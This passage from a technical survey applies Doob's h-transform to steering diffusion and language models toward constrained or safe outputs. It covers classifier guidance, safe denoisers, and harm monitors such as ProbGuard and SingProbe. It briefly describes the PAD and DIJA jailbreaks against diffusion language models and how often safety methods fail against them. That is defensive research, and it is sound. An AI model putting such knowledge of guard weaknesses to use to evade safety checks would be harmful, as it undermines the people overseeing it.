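Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, work out how far this step-exact decoder is from the h-transform. They define $Z(x'; x)$ as the probability of a valid text if every position still masked in $x'$ gets a token drawn independently from the predictions the network made at $x$. The backward pass computes this quantity. The step-exact decoder moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

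$$p(x' \mid x)\, \frac{Z(x'; x)}{Z(x; x)} ,$$

which has the same form as the h-transform.

Each step of the decoder is an exact h-transform of a generator whose predictions are frozen at $x$. In this frozen generator, filling in one position never changes the predictions for another, so the order in which it fills the positions makes no difference, and its chance of a valid ending from $x'$ is exactly $Z(x'; x)$. These sums are therefore its h-function.

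The real generator isn't frozen. After each step, the network makes new predictions from the new text, and the decoder freezes those instead. An intermediate state $x_t$ therefore has two values: $Z(x_t; x_{t-1})$ when the decoder chooses it, and $Z(x_t; x_t)$ when the decoder moves on from it. For a whole run, the factors multiply to

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{Z(x_{t+1}; x_t)}{Z(x_t; x_t)} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x_T \in S]}{Z(x_0; x_0)} \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{Z(x_t; x_{t-1})}{Z(x_t; x_t)} .$$

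With the true $h$, the last product would cancel, but here it remains and generally differs between valid runs. Thimmaiah and colleagues call $Z(x_t; x_t)/Z(x_t; x_{t-1})$ the re-freezing ratio. A ratio above 1 means the old predictions underestimated the chance of a valid ending from $x_t$, so the decoder gives too little weight to runs through that state.

Their three-token example shows the effect. The only tokens are a and b, and a valid text is any number of a's followed by at least one b. The third token is already b. The generator fills the second position before the first, and it initially gives a and b equal probability at both.

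- If the second token is a, only aab is valid. The initial predictions give the required first token probability 0.5, so $Z = 0.5$.
- If the second token is b, both abb and bbb are valid, so $Z = 1$.

The step-exact decoder therefore chooses `a` with probability $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$. But once the second token is `a`, the network's prediction for the first position changes, and `a` now has probability 0.9 there. The true $h$ of that branch is 0.9 rather than 0.5, so the h-transform chooses it with probability $0.9/(0.9+1) = 9/19$, or about 47%. Rejection sampling gives the same probability, because the unmodified generator produces `aab` in 45% of runs and a valid text in 95%, and $0.45/0.95 = 9/19$.

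The re-freezing ratio is $0.9/0.5 = 9/5$. The decoder computes the new value of 0.9 one step too late, after it has chosen the branch. Thimmaiah and colleagues propose a correction, TWISTER, that uses these ratios to reweight several runs in parallel.

Plain masking would choose a with probability 1/2 here, which happens to be closer to 9/19 than the step-exact decoder's 1/3, so looking ahead with outdated predictions can be worse than not weighing the endings.

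The bias disappears if the product of re-freezing ratios is the same for every valid run. This holds when there is no constraint, or when the generator fills all positions in a single step, since it then never revises its predictions. But a single step is a poor remedy because the generator would have to choose every token independently. Dang and Ermon found that even reducing the number of steps from 256 to 16 sharply lowered the accuracy of unconstrained models.

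Thimmaiah and colleagues also measured the bias in six trained models, using 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Complete texts vary too much to compare their probabilities directly, so the team sorted each model's most probable tokens into a few classes and treated every output as a string of class labels. For each model and number of steps, they drew 40,000 unconstrained samples, kept the valid ones, which follow the conditional law, and measured the total variation distance between these and 10,000 constrained samples. Two independent parts of the valid sample also differ by chance, so only a distance above that level counts as bias. They found the bias in trained models as well as in the constructed example.

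Checking the outputs' format would not have revealed it. In a separate test on 94 formatting tasks, Thimmaiah and colleagues compared *DINGO*, the step-exact decoder and TWISTER. With all three methods and all six models, every output was valid JSON, a common data format, and 98% or 99% matched the requested layout. The methods differ in how often they produce each valid output, which these scores do not measure.

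### Why the true h-function remains out of reach

Computing $h$ with the revised predictions from the start takes an extra run of the network for every partly filled text that the generator could reach. The three-token example needs only two extra runs, one for each choice of the second token, but texts of ordinary length need far too many. The frozen sum $Z(x; x)$ needs a single run.

The automaton doesn't help with this part of the problem, because a neural network can make different predictions after two texts that lead to the same automaton state, so each text needs its own value of $h$. In the coin-tossing example, two such texts had the same $h$ because the coin behaved identically after both. Park and colleagues describe the same obstacle for models that write from left to right, where the probability of the last token depends on every earlier token through a non-linear network, so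 the sum over continuations doesn't break up into smaller sums.

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation, which is why Thimmaiah and colleagues could use it as their reference.

### What harm lacks by comparison

An automaton identifies exactly which tokens leave no valid completion. A sampler that gives those tokens probability zero never breaks the rule, even if its estimate of $h$ is very poor. Errors in $h$ then affect only how often each valid output appears.

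No comparable program exists for harm. An automaton can ban the name of a poison, but not every description of how to make it. Correctly formatted output can also be harmful. Dang and Ermon warn that misuse of their decoder could produce well-formed but malicious requests to software. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee to what the decoder can emit, which doesn't cover whether a generated program does what it should.

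For harm, even the labels of finished texts are estimates. If some unsafe texts are labelled safe, an $h$ calculated perfectly from those labels would still steer the generator towards them. Dang, Song and colleagues point out that earlier methods for steering language models with trained classifiers do not guarantee that the output satisfies the constraint.

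## Learning the probability of a safe outcome from labelled samples

Without a program that computes $h$, we can still estimate it from labelled examples if we have a judge for finished outputs. The generator completes a half-finished output, the judge labels the result safe (1) or unsafe (0), and we store the half-finished state with that label. A single label carries little information about $h$, since it is 1 or 0 even where $h$ is 0.7. But the average label over many similar states approaches $h$, and a neural network trained to predict the labels learns this average.

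### Why the best prediction is h

At state B in the two-choice example, half of the runs end safely. Suppose a network has to give a single number $q$ there, and training penalises the squared difference between $q$ and the label. At any state where a safe ending has probability $h$, the average penalty is

$$h(1-q)^2 + (1-h)\,q^2 = (q-h)^2 + h(1-h) .$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q=h$. The best prediction at B is therefore 0.5, even though no single run has that label. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead, where the penalty is $-\log q$ for a safe ending and $-\log(1-q)$ for an unsafe one. The average penalty is then convex in $q$ with slope $(q-h)/(q(1-q))$, so its only minimum is again at $q=h$.

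The argument holds at each state separately, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with either loss gives $h$ at every state the training data cover. Because of the leftover term $h(1-h)$, even a perfect network has an average squared error of 0.25 at B, so the size of the training loss doesn't show how close the learned h-function $\hat h$ is to $h$.

### Classifier guidance

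Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They trained a classifier to predict an image's class from noisy copies of it. At each generation step, they added the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the desired class to the diffusion model's score.

If the class is "safe", this is the h-transform with a learned $h$. The classifier estimates the probability that a noisy state belongs to a safe image, and the gradient of its logarithm is the extra drift. With a guidance scale $\gamma$, the drift becomes

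$$b_t(x) + \gamma\, g_t^2\, \nabla \log \hat h_t(x) .$$

Only $\gamma = 1$ matches the h-transform, and only if $\hat h$ is exact.

Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, found that the choice of loss made little difference. They trained two networks of nearly the same size on the same labels, one with squared error plus two minor smoothing terms and the other with cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 5$, both networks got at least 95.9% of images to satisfy each of four constraints, with similar image quality.

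### Noised data or the generator's own runs

One way to get noisy states for training is to add noise to finished, labelled images, as Jaiswal and Farooque do. A single formula takes a clean image to any noise level, so each labelled image supplies training pairs at every level without running the generator. For small photographs, training took a little over seven minutes on one graphics card.

Guo and colleagues use the generator's own runs instead. They let the unmodified model generate samples, label each result, and fit $\hat h$ to that label at every state along the way:

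$$\min_{\hat h}\; \mathbb{E} \int_0^T \big(\hat h_t(X_t) - \mathbf{1}[X_T \in S]\big)^2\, dt .$$

They call this the martingale loss, because the true $h$ is a martingale along such runs. It requires far more computation. For a comparison on handwritten digits, Jaiswal and Farooque also trained a network on the generator's runs. Producing 5,000 labelled outcomes took 5,000,000 evaluations of the diffusion model.

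A dataset of labelled images may not contain the kinds of harmful image that the generator produces. The generator's own runs do contain them, but if the base unsafe rate is 0.001, 5,000 runs include only about five unsafe results, which is very little data for learning which runs are likely to end in an unsafe image.

The two sources also lead to different functions. Noised data give the probability that a noisy image came from a safe image in the dataset, which we can write as $h^{\text{data}}$. The generator's runs give $h^{\text{model}}$, the probability that this generator will turn the noisy image into a safe one. Only $h^{\text{model}}$ gives an exact h-transform of the generator. The two agree if the generator reproduces the data perfectly. Otherwise, under technical conditions, Jaiswal and Farooque show that

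$$h^{\text{data}}_t(x) - h^{\text{model}}_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^T g_u^2\; e_u(X_u)\cdot \nabla h^{\text{data}}_u(X_u)\, du \;\Big|\; X_t = x\right],$$

where $e_u$ is the true score minus the learned score, and the average is over the generator's runs from $x$. A score error therefore matters only to the extent that it points along the slope of $h$, towards or away from safety.

Shortening the sampler reveals a difference between noised data and the generator's runs. One of Jaiswal and Farooque's constraints requires that more than 5% of an image's pixels be clearly red. They measured how well $\hat h$ was calibrated, meaning whether about 70% of the states with a predicted probability of 0.7 led to an image that was red enough. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. With the full 1,000 steps, it was 0.051 both on noised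 data and on the generator's runs. They then cut the sampler to 100 steps, a common way to save time. The share of images that were red enough rose from 31.5% to 46.0%, and the calibration error on the generator's runs rose to 0.155, while on noised data it was 0.049. For a constraint on brightness, the shorter sampler didn't change the share of images that met it, and the errors stayed at 0.023 and 0.024.

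Guidance still worked with the poorly calibrated $\hat h$, and 99.5% of the images were red enough with $\gamma = 2$. But the shorter sampler happened to make images that met the constraint more common. A shortcut that made harmful images more common would cause $\hat h$ to overestimate the probability of a safe image, and testing on noised data alone wouldn't reveal the error.

### Learning the slope as well as the value

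The sampler never uses $\hat h$ directly. It uses $\nabla \hat h / \hat h$, and a network can be nearly right about $h$ everywhere and still have the wrong slope, for instance if small ripples cover its output. Guo and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict $\nabla h$. Over a short stretch of a run, of length $\Delta$, they multiply the change in $h$ by the movement of the $k$-th coordinate:

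$$\frac{\big(h_{t+\Delta}(X_{t+\Delta}) - h_t(X_t)\big)\big(X^k_{t+\Delta} - X^k_t\big)}{g_t^2\,\Delta} .$$

If $h$ increases with that coordinate, the two changes tend to have the same sign. The random movements in different coordinates are independent, so the effects of the others average out, leaving the slope of $h$ in direction $k$. Since $h$ is unknown, Guo and colleagues use their first network's $\hat h$ in its place and fit the second network to the results with what they call the covariation loss.

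They tested both versions on distributions for which they could write down the generator's score exactly. The first test used a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, conditioned on exceeding 3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target, was 0.0694 with the slope taken from $\hat h$ and 0.0437 with the slope learned separately. In a two-dimensional test, learning the slope separately reduced the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0.3451 to 0.0765. Learning the slope helps, but neither version is exact. In the first test, the p-values were below $10^{-49}$, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the samples and the target. Errors in the generator's score can't explain it either, because the score was exact.

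A financial test shows the same weakness. Guo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the daily returns of four stocks and conditioned it on a fall of more than 5% in Tesla's shares over ten days. Among the model's own samples that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio lost 2.2% on average over the last five days. With guidance at the theoretical value, $\gamma = 1$, the loss was 0.01% when the slope was taken from $\hat h$ and 0.36% when it was learned separately. To get closer to 2.2%, they raised $\gamma$ to 5 for the first method and 2 for the second. In these tests, a large $\gamma$ makes up for a slope that is too weak or points partly the wrong way.

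Guo and colleagues also conditioned an exponential distribution with mean 1 on exceeding 1. About 9% of the guided samples still fell below 1, compared with 63% without guidance. They consider allowing some samples below the threshold more realistic than a strict cut-off for simulating hospital queues. If values below 1 were harmful outputs, however, about 9% of the guided outputs would still be unsafe.

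In *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) keep a single network and change the loss. They train on noised data and add $\lambda$ times the average of $|\nabla \hat h|^2$ to the squared error, which discourages ripples in $\hat h$. The penalty also makes $\hat h$ slightly flatter than the true $h$, so $\lambda$ has to be small, but a smaller $\lambda$ suppresses the ripples less.

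As Jaiswal and Farooque point out, the guarantees for this method require the weight of every finished sample to stay above some positive minimum, which rules out a label of 0. One could give unsafe outputs a small weight $\epsilon$ instead, but then even an exact sampler would produce some of them. Its unsafe rate would be

$$\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\delta+\delta\,\epsilon} ,$$

or about 1% for $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

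Denker and colleagues train a small network to output the correction directly, without learning $h$, and leave the large model unchanged. Chang and colleagues object that this requires samples from the target distribution. For safety, such samples are easy to get, since most outputs are safe. But Jaiswal and Farooque note that learning the correction directly uses only the samples that satisfy the constraint, so the unsafe examples go unused.

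### Estimating h during generation

With enough computing power, one can do without training. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, pause at each step, let the unmodified generator complete the sample $M$ times, and take the share of good endings as $\hat h$. For the slope, they use the identity

$$\nabla h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[X_T \in S]\; \nabla_x \log p(X_{t+1} \mid x) \;\big|\; X_t = x\big] .$$

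The gradient inside the average depends on the random kick in the first step of each continuation. If continuations end safely more often when that kick is to the right, the average points to the right. The average doesn't include the judge's gradient, so the judge can be any program, or even a person.

The method, called DOIT, is slow in this form. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 39.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.26 seconds without guidance, and neither figure includes the time for judging the results. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when good outcomes are rare. At a state where only 1% of continuations are safe, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 sampled continuations is safe. The estimate of $h$ is then 0, and the method provides no guidance where it matters most. At a state where every continuation is safe, the average of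 32 random noise samples isn't exactly zero, so the method adds a small push in a random direction. *D-DOIT* (2026) adapts the approach to diffusion models with discrete states and applies it to the design of DNA sequences.

### Judging a guess of the finished sample

Predicting the finished sample in one step and judging the prediction takes much less computation. In a diffusion model, a simple formula converts the score at a noisy state into the average of all the clean images that could have produced that state. Many methods apply a classifier $f$ to this average image, and so replace $h = \mathbb{E}[f(X_T)]$ with $f(\mathbb{E}[X_T])$.

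The one-step guess can be completely different from $h$. Suppose a sample is a single number, safe if it lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and a noisy state will end at $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. Both endings are unsafe, so $h = 0$. Their average is 0, which is safe, so the one-step guess is 1. With images, the average of several sharp harmful pictures can be a blur that a harm classifier classifies as safe.

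The one-step guess also gets the slope wrong. In the earlier example of Brownian motion that has to end above 0, $h$ rises smoothly with the position $x$. The one-step guess is 1 for every positive $x$ and 0 for every negative $x$, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump and provides no steering. Methods of this kind therefore need a judge with a smooth score.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues compromise by drawing $M$ possible next states, making a one-step guess from each, and averaging the judge's scores. This cut the time per image to 1.71 seconds. When the judge scored visual appeal, the average score rose from 6.37 without guidance to 6.73, about the same as the 6.71 they got from full simulation. However, the guesses differ only by the noise of a single step, so they cover much less of the range of possible endings. That may be enough for a gradual quality such as visual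 appeal, but in the example with endings at $-1$ and $1$, the guesses would still mislead the sampler for most of the run.

Jaiswal and Farooque got mixed results when they compared their method with one of this kind, which drew five candidates at each step, judged a one-step guess from each, and kept the best candidate. On handwritten digits, the rival method's success rate was 100%, compared with 95.1% for theirs, but it needed nearly six times as much computation. When the task was to make Stable Diffusion produce grey images, the rival method raised the share of grey images only from 7.2% to 9.0%, probably because all five guesses usually failed the test, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

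### Building the correction into the generator

All these methods leave the generator unchanged, whereas *DOHF* (2026) trains the correction into it. Each round generates samples with the current model, estimates the correction from them, and trains the model to include it, so the next round starts from a better model. This helps when the original model almost never produces a good output. In tests on rare modes, tables of numbers with constraints, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model adapted faster than it did with a correction based on a fixed model.

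Repeated rounds can move the model too far from the original if the judge gives a graded score. Conditioning twice on a yes-or-no label has the same effect as conditioning once, but reweighting by a safe score $c$ in each of $k$ rounds multiplies the original probabilities by $c^k$. After ten rounds, outputs with a score of 0.9 lose almost two thirds of their weight relative to outputs with a score of 1. To stay close to the original model, the procedure has to track how much the model has already changed.

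| Approach | What it needs | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noised data (Jaiswal and Farooque) | Labelled finished samples | $h^{\text{data}}$ | Training one small network |
| Generator's runs (Guo and colleagues) | Runs of the generator with final labels | $h^{\text{model}}$ and its slope | Thousands of full runs, two networks |
| Gradient penalty (Chang and colleagues) | Samples with positive weights | $h^{\text{data}}$ with a more reliable slope | Choosing $\lambda$, some bias |
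| Full simulation (Zhu and colleagues) | A judge available during generation | $h^{\text{model}}$ and its slope at the current state | About 31 times the usual generation time |
| Fine-tuning (*DOHF*) | A judge and repeated rounds of generation | A correction for the current model | Retraining the generator |

### How far a learned h falls short of the exact one

Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments are the most detailed test of a learned $h$ with yes-or-no labels. Their main generator is the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. The four constraints are simple properties of the pixels: enough red, many edges, a bright upper half, and pale colours. A short program labels the training images and checks the results, so the labels contain no errors.

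Without guidance, the share of images that met each constraint ranged from 16.5% to 31.3%. With $\gamma = 5$, it rose to 100% for three of the four constraints and 95.9% for pale colours. With $\gamma = 1$, the value that matches the h-transform, the share was lower than with $\gamma = 5$, at 80.3% for red and 90.9% for a bright upper half. In a two-dimensional example where the team could compute $h$ exactly, $\gamma = 1$ was enough to bring all 2,000 samples into the required region.

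Raising $\gamma$ closes most of the gap but changes the images. Jaiswal and Farooque measured the change with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real images that meet the constraint; lower is better. For the red constraint, the distance rose from 49.4 at $\gamma = 1$ to 58.2 at $\gamma = 5$ and about 93 at $\gamma = 15$. A sampler with a large $\gamma$ satisfies the constraint more often but no longer targets the conditional law.

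Constraints on what a picture shows were harder to enforce. In separate tests at $\gamma = 15$, guidance raised the share of cat images from 14.2% to 71.5% and the share of ship images from 7.2% to 87.5%, measured with a second classifier. Harm usually depends on what a picture shows, so these two tests are probably a better guide to safety than the test on the amount of red.

### The size of each push

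Some methods rescale the guidance gradient to a fixed length, so that every sample gets a push of the same size. This keeps the computation stable but discards information about how strong each push should be. The h-transform divides the slope of $h$ by $h$ itself, so for the same slope, a sample with a 10% chance of a safe outcome gets nine times the push of a sample with a 90% chance.

To test how much it matters that the size of the push varies between samples, Jaiswal and Farooque kept the direction of each push and the average size at each step, and changed only how the total was divided among the samples. When every sample got an equal push, the share of images that met the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 points. With the first of three independently trained classifiers, it fell from 99.0% to 80.6% for red and from 99.7% to 82.5% for a bright upper half. Image quality hardly changed.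 Making the push proportional to $1/\hat h$ recovered 35% to 46% of the loss for red and 60% to 69% for brightness. The equal push also did worse in all 26 further set-ups, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

The push should also vary over the course of a run. While the image is still almost pure noise, $h$ is nearly constant, so the unscaled gradient is small. With handwritten digits, the variance of $\hat h$ was 492 times smaller at noise level 900 of 1,000 than at level 100. Rescaling gives the gradient its full length even at this early stage, when its direction is mostly error. For the red constraint at $\gamma = 5$, guidance with rescaled gradients produced many near-copies of a red field with a small object in it, and the Fréchet distance rose to 187.0, compared with 62.8 for the same classifier without rescaling.

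Rescaling did slightly better on Stable Diffusion, where a classifier with rescaled gradients reached 65.1% at its best setting, compared with 60.0% for Jaiswal and Farooque's method at its strongest. They don't claim that their finding about equal pushes extends to Stable Diffusion.

### Molecules, Stable Diffusion and the remaining violations

On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the constraint limited a molecule's weight and the number of sites that can form hydrogen bonds, and was modelled on a rule of thumb for drugs. Guidance at $\gamma = 10$ raised the share of generated molecules that met the constraint from 54.3% to 96.8%. At $\gamma = 50$ the share reached 99.5%, but only 63.2% of the molecules were distinct, compared with 98.0% without guidance.

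On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance towards grey images raised their share from 7.2% to 60.0% at $\gamma = 75$. The network used for this guidance classified 94.7% to 98.4% of noisy test images correctly. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 6% of the training images were grey and a network that always answered "not grey" would have been right about 94% of the time.

A safety policy usually covers several harms, and operators would like to train a network for each and combine them. If the constraints are independent given the current state, their h-functions multiply, so the gradients of their logarithms add. Jaiswal and Farooque tried this with two conflicting constraints, one requiring enough red and the other requiring pale colours. Without guidance, 0.5% of images met both, and adding the two gradients raised this to 83.4% at $\gamma = 10$, even though the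 independence condition did not hold.

None of these constraints concerns harm, and for most of them a program can check without error whether a sample passes. Even so, 96.8% on the molecular filter means that 3.2% of the molecules still violated it. Wrong labels can't explain these violations, because the same program labelled the training molecules and checked the results. The violations may be partly because the guidance acted on the atoms but not on the bonds between them, so the correction would have been incomplete even with a perfect $h$.

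The figure doesn't carry over directly to safety, because 45.7% of the molecules violated the filter without guidance, whereas a language model or image generator may produce harmful outputs for one request in a thousand. In all of Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments, at least a fifth of the unguided samples violated the constraint, so the results don't show whether a learned $h$ can reduce violations that are already rare.

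## Methods built to keep diffusion models and language models safe

Grey images and light molecules are convenient test cases, but operators mostly need to avoid harmful pictures and text, which several methods from 2025 and 2026 address directly. Most use the h-function under another name, such as "value", "risk" or "unsafe odds", and each replaces part of the exact h-transform with something easier to compute.

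### The safe denoiser

Kim and colleagues introduced the safe denoiser for images in 2025. It shifts a diffusion model's one-step prediction away from unsafe samples without retraining the model. This prediction is the average of all the clean samples that could have led to the current noisy state. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) restate the safe denoiser's central formula and apply it to text.

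Let $E$ be the ordinary prediction at a noisy state $x$, and let $E_{\text{safe}}$ and $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the averages over only the safe or only the unsafe clean samples. Given $x$, the clean sample is safe with probability $h_t(x)$, so by the law of total expectation

$$E = h_t(x)\,E_{\text{safe}} + \big(1-h_t(x)\big)\,E_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E + \frac{1-h_t(x)}{h_t(x)}\,\big(E - E_{\text{unsafe}}\big) .$$

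The correction moves the prediction directly away from the unsafe average, and its weight is the odds that the sample is unsafe. Suppose the clean sample is 1 (safe) with probability 0.8 and $-1$ (unsafe) with probability 0.2. The ordinary prediction is 0.6 and the weight is 0.25, so the corrected prediction is $0.6 + 0.25 \times 1.6 = 1$.

This is the h-transform in different notation. With the shrinking factor $\alpha_t$ and the noise level $\sigma_t$ from training, the model's score is $(\alpha_t E - x)/\sigma_t^2$. For a model of the safe samples alone, it is $(\alpha_t E_{\text{safe}} - x)/\sigma_t^2$. The gradient of $\log h_t$ is the difference between these two scores:

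$$\nabla \log h_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\big(E_{\text{safe}} - E\big) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\;\frac{1-h_t(x)}{h_t(x)}\,\big(E - E_{\text{unsafe}}\big) .$$

A sampler that uses $E_{\text{safe}}$ in place of $E$ therefore has exactly the drift of the h-transform, provided the model reproduces its training data. The direction of the push comes from comparing two predictions, and only its length depends on $h$, so the sampler doesn't need to differentiate a classifier.

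In practice, neither $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ nor the weight is available. The method estimates $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ by averaging a finite set of bad examples, where examples count more if they could more easily have led to the current noisy state. Harmful content that resembles none of the examples has no effect on the average.

The weight is the harder part. By Bayes' rule, the unsafe odds are

$$\frac{1-h_t(x)}{h_t(x)} = \frac{P(U)\,p_t(x \mid U)}{P(S)\,p_t(x \mid S)} ,$$

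where $p_t(x \mid U)$ and $p_t(x \mid S)$ are the densities of noisy unsafe and noisy safe samples. The bad examples give an estimate of $p_t(x \mid U)$, but $p_t(x \mid S)$ requires a sum over all the safe training data, which can run to billions of examples, at every sampling step. The method replaces everything except $p_t(x \mid U)$ with a constant $\eta$ that the operator tunes.

This substitution can be badly wrong. For example, unsafe samples might contribute equally to two noisy states, with $P(U)\,p_t(x \mid U) = 0.01$ at both. If the safe samples contribute 0.09 at the first state and 0.001 at the second, the correct weights are 1/9 and 10. The approximation gives both states the same weight because it does not use the safe data.

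### Text diffusion

In text, the clean sample at each position is a single token, so the average becomes a list of token probabilities. A masked diffusion language model already outputs this list for every blank position. SAD, the method of Yusuf and colleagues, divides each token's probability by its probability in the unsafe examples, raises that ratio to the power of the weight from the formula above, and multiplies the token's original probability by the result.

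Measuring whether an example could have led to the current state is harder for text than for images. Each position in a masked example holds either the example's own token or a blank, so a single different token in the current state makes the likelihood zero. After a few steps, the generated text no longer matches any example. SAD therefore reduces the likelihood by a large factor for each mismatch instead of setting it to zero. It also takes an average per token, because the product over hundreds of positions would be too small to have any effect.

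As a side effect of this repair, the weight is close to $\eta$ while nearly every position is still blank, because the averaged likelihood is then close to 1 for any prompt. The exact weight at the start is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is only 0.048 for a prompt with a base unsafe rate of 4.6%.

SAD departs from the h-transform in two further ways. It corrects each position separately, whereas the h-transform also accounts for how tokens combine when the generator fills several positions in one step. SAD also usually acts only during the first quarter of the steps, because later or longer corrections mostly damaged the text. After that the generator runs unmodified, so the rate of unsafe outputs that remains equals the average of $1-h$ over the states where the steering stopped.

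The gains are modest. Yusuf and colleagues had two models continue toxic prompts from a standard collection, and a harm classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the continuations. With 1,000 bad examples, the share judged unsafe for the smaller model, MDLM, fell from 38.4% to between 32.6% and 33.4%, depending on the source of the examples. For LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, it fell from 19.8% to between 14.8% and 17.6% with 500 examples. The best results came from examples drawn from the same collection as the prompts.

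In a separate test, SAD worked slightly better with 1,000 examples than with 5,000, although more examples should bring the estimate of $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ closer to the truth. MDLM's unsafe share was 37.8% without SAD, 31.2% with 1,000 examples and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the weaker result with 5,000 to dilution, as irrelevant examples take weight from the relevant ones. On LLaDA, the correction had a modest computational overhead, reducing throughput by 18% when applied for 64 of 256 steps, and the number of examples hardly affected the speed.

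SAD's results against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, depended on the attack. The PAD attack pushes a diffusion model to commit early to a harmful answer, and SAD reduced the attack's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 from 43.6% to 29.0%. The DIJA attack surrounds the blanks with harmful text, and SAD only reduced its success rate from 64.3% to 62.8%.

On ordinary jailbreak prompts, SAD moved the distribution of LLaDA-Instruct's answers far from the conditional law. Without SAD, 87.4% of the answers contained a typical refusal phrase and 4.6% were harmful. With SAD, 4.2% were harmful, but only 6.6% contained a refusal phrase, though the new answers may have been harmless in other ways. Exact conditioning removes only harmful answers, so at least 82.8% of the answers would still have contained a refusal phrase. An excessive push may be part of the reason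 for the shift, since $\eta$ was 2 in this test, about forty times the exact starting weight for a prompt with an unsafe rate of 4.6%.

Five months later, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) made the correction more selective with a revised method, SADDER, in *The Tokens Strike Back*. They use pairs of harmful and safe answers to compute the model's average internal activations for each kind. During generation, they correct a position only if its activations are closer to the harmful average. They report a better balance of safety, quality and cost than existing methods, but state that SAD as implemented has no theoretical safety guarantee.

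They also prove that the new correction is exact only if its strength at each position equals the unsafe odds there. This result allows the safe distribution to differ between positions. If safety is instead a property of the whole text, as in the definition of $S$, the odds are the same at every position. Skipping some positions is then exact only if $E$ and $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ agree there. SADDER therefore pushes in the same direction as the h-transform wherever it acts, but it replaces the odds with SAD's rough estimate, which a yes-or-no test switches on or off at each position.

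### Predicting how an unfinished answer will end

When a language model has written the text $u$, the h-transform multiplies the probability of each next token $a$ by $h(ua)/h(u)$. The model already provides the token probabilities, so only $h$ still has to be found.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train *ProbGuard* to estimate this probability directly. They define the risk of a partial answer as the probability that its continuation will be unsafe, which is $1-h$. To get each training target, they stop a model after 5 to 15 tokens, sample 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, have a learned judge label each one, and average the labels. ProbGuard takes as input the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. It doesn't need the model's internal activations, so one ProbGuard can serve several language models.

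Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard's predictions on new prompts by comparing them with the share of unsafe continuations among fresh samples. For Qwen3-8B on one of three datasets, the mean squared error was 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for the best existing method, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier for unfinished text. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard's error was on average 79.6% lower than the best competitor's. Part of this advantage comes from training ProbGuard on the same kind of target used in the test, whereas many of the competitors only learned to label text as safe or unsafe.

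An error of 0.0141 corresponds to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points, but the true error is smaller because the comparison values are noisy. When half of the continuations from a state are unsafe, the unsafe share among 16 samples has a variance of 0.0156 from sampling alone. Small risks also rarely show up in 16 samples. If one continuation in a thousand is unsafe, all 16 samples are safe 98% of the time, and the training target is then zero. ProbGuard also learned only from harmful prompts, so this error does not measure its accuracy on everyday requests, where $\delta$ is small.

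Huang and colleagues use the estimate to stop an answer rather than steer it. After the first ten tokens, this kept the success rate of six jailbreak attacks at or below 1%. In the two-choice example, stopping every run at B removes 50 of the 59 unsafe endings per 1,000 runs, but it also removes 50 safe ones and leaves the nine unsafe endings that pass through A. ProbGuard keeps the exact definition of $h$, apart from the judge's errors, and replaces the reweighting with a cut-off.

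*SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes a small network that takes as input the activations a language model already produces. At every token, it scores how unsafe the answer is so far. This adds less than 0.5% to the computation needed to run the model, but the score does not follow the definition of h in Doob's h-transform, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The team released versions for 29 open-weight models.

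SingProbe's training data consist of finished answers with one label each. The team considered sampling continuations from each partial answer, as Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers did, but decided this would take too much computation. If all tokens had equal weight, training on the final label would teach the network to estimate the share of unsafe answers among training answers that begin the same way. This share would still differ from $1-h$, because many of the answers come from public datasets and other models.

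The weights are deliberately unequal, however. The harmless opening of an unsafe answer counts for less in training than the same opening in a safe one. Suppose half of the answers that begin in a certain way turn out unsafe, and the opening counts a quarter as much in those. The best score at that point is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.2$$

instead of 0.5. This is useful in a monitor that should stay silent until harm appears. An h-transform needs the opposite, a warning while the harmful and the harmless continuation are both still possible, so accurate detection by SingProbe is no evidence that its score predicts continuations well.

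### Reweighting tokens or deleting them

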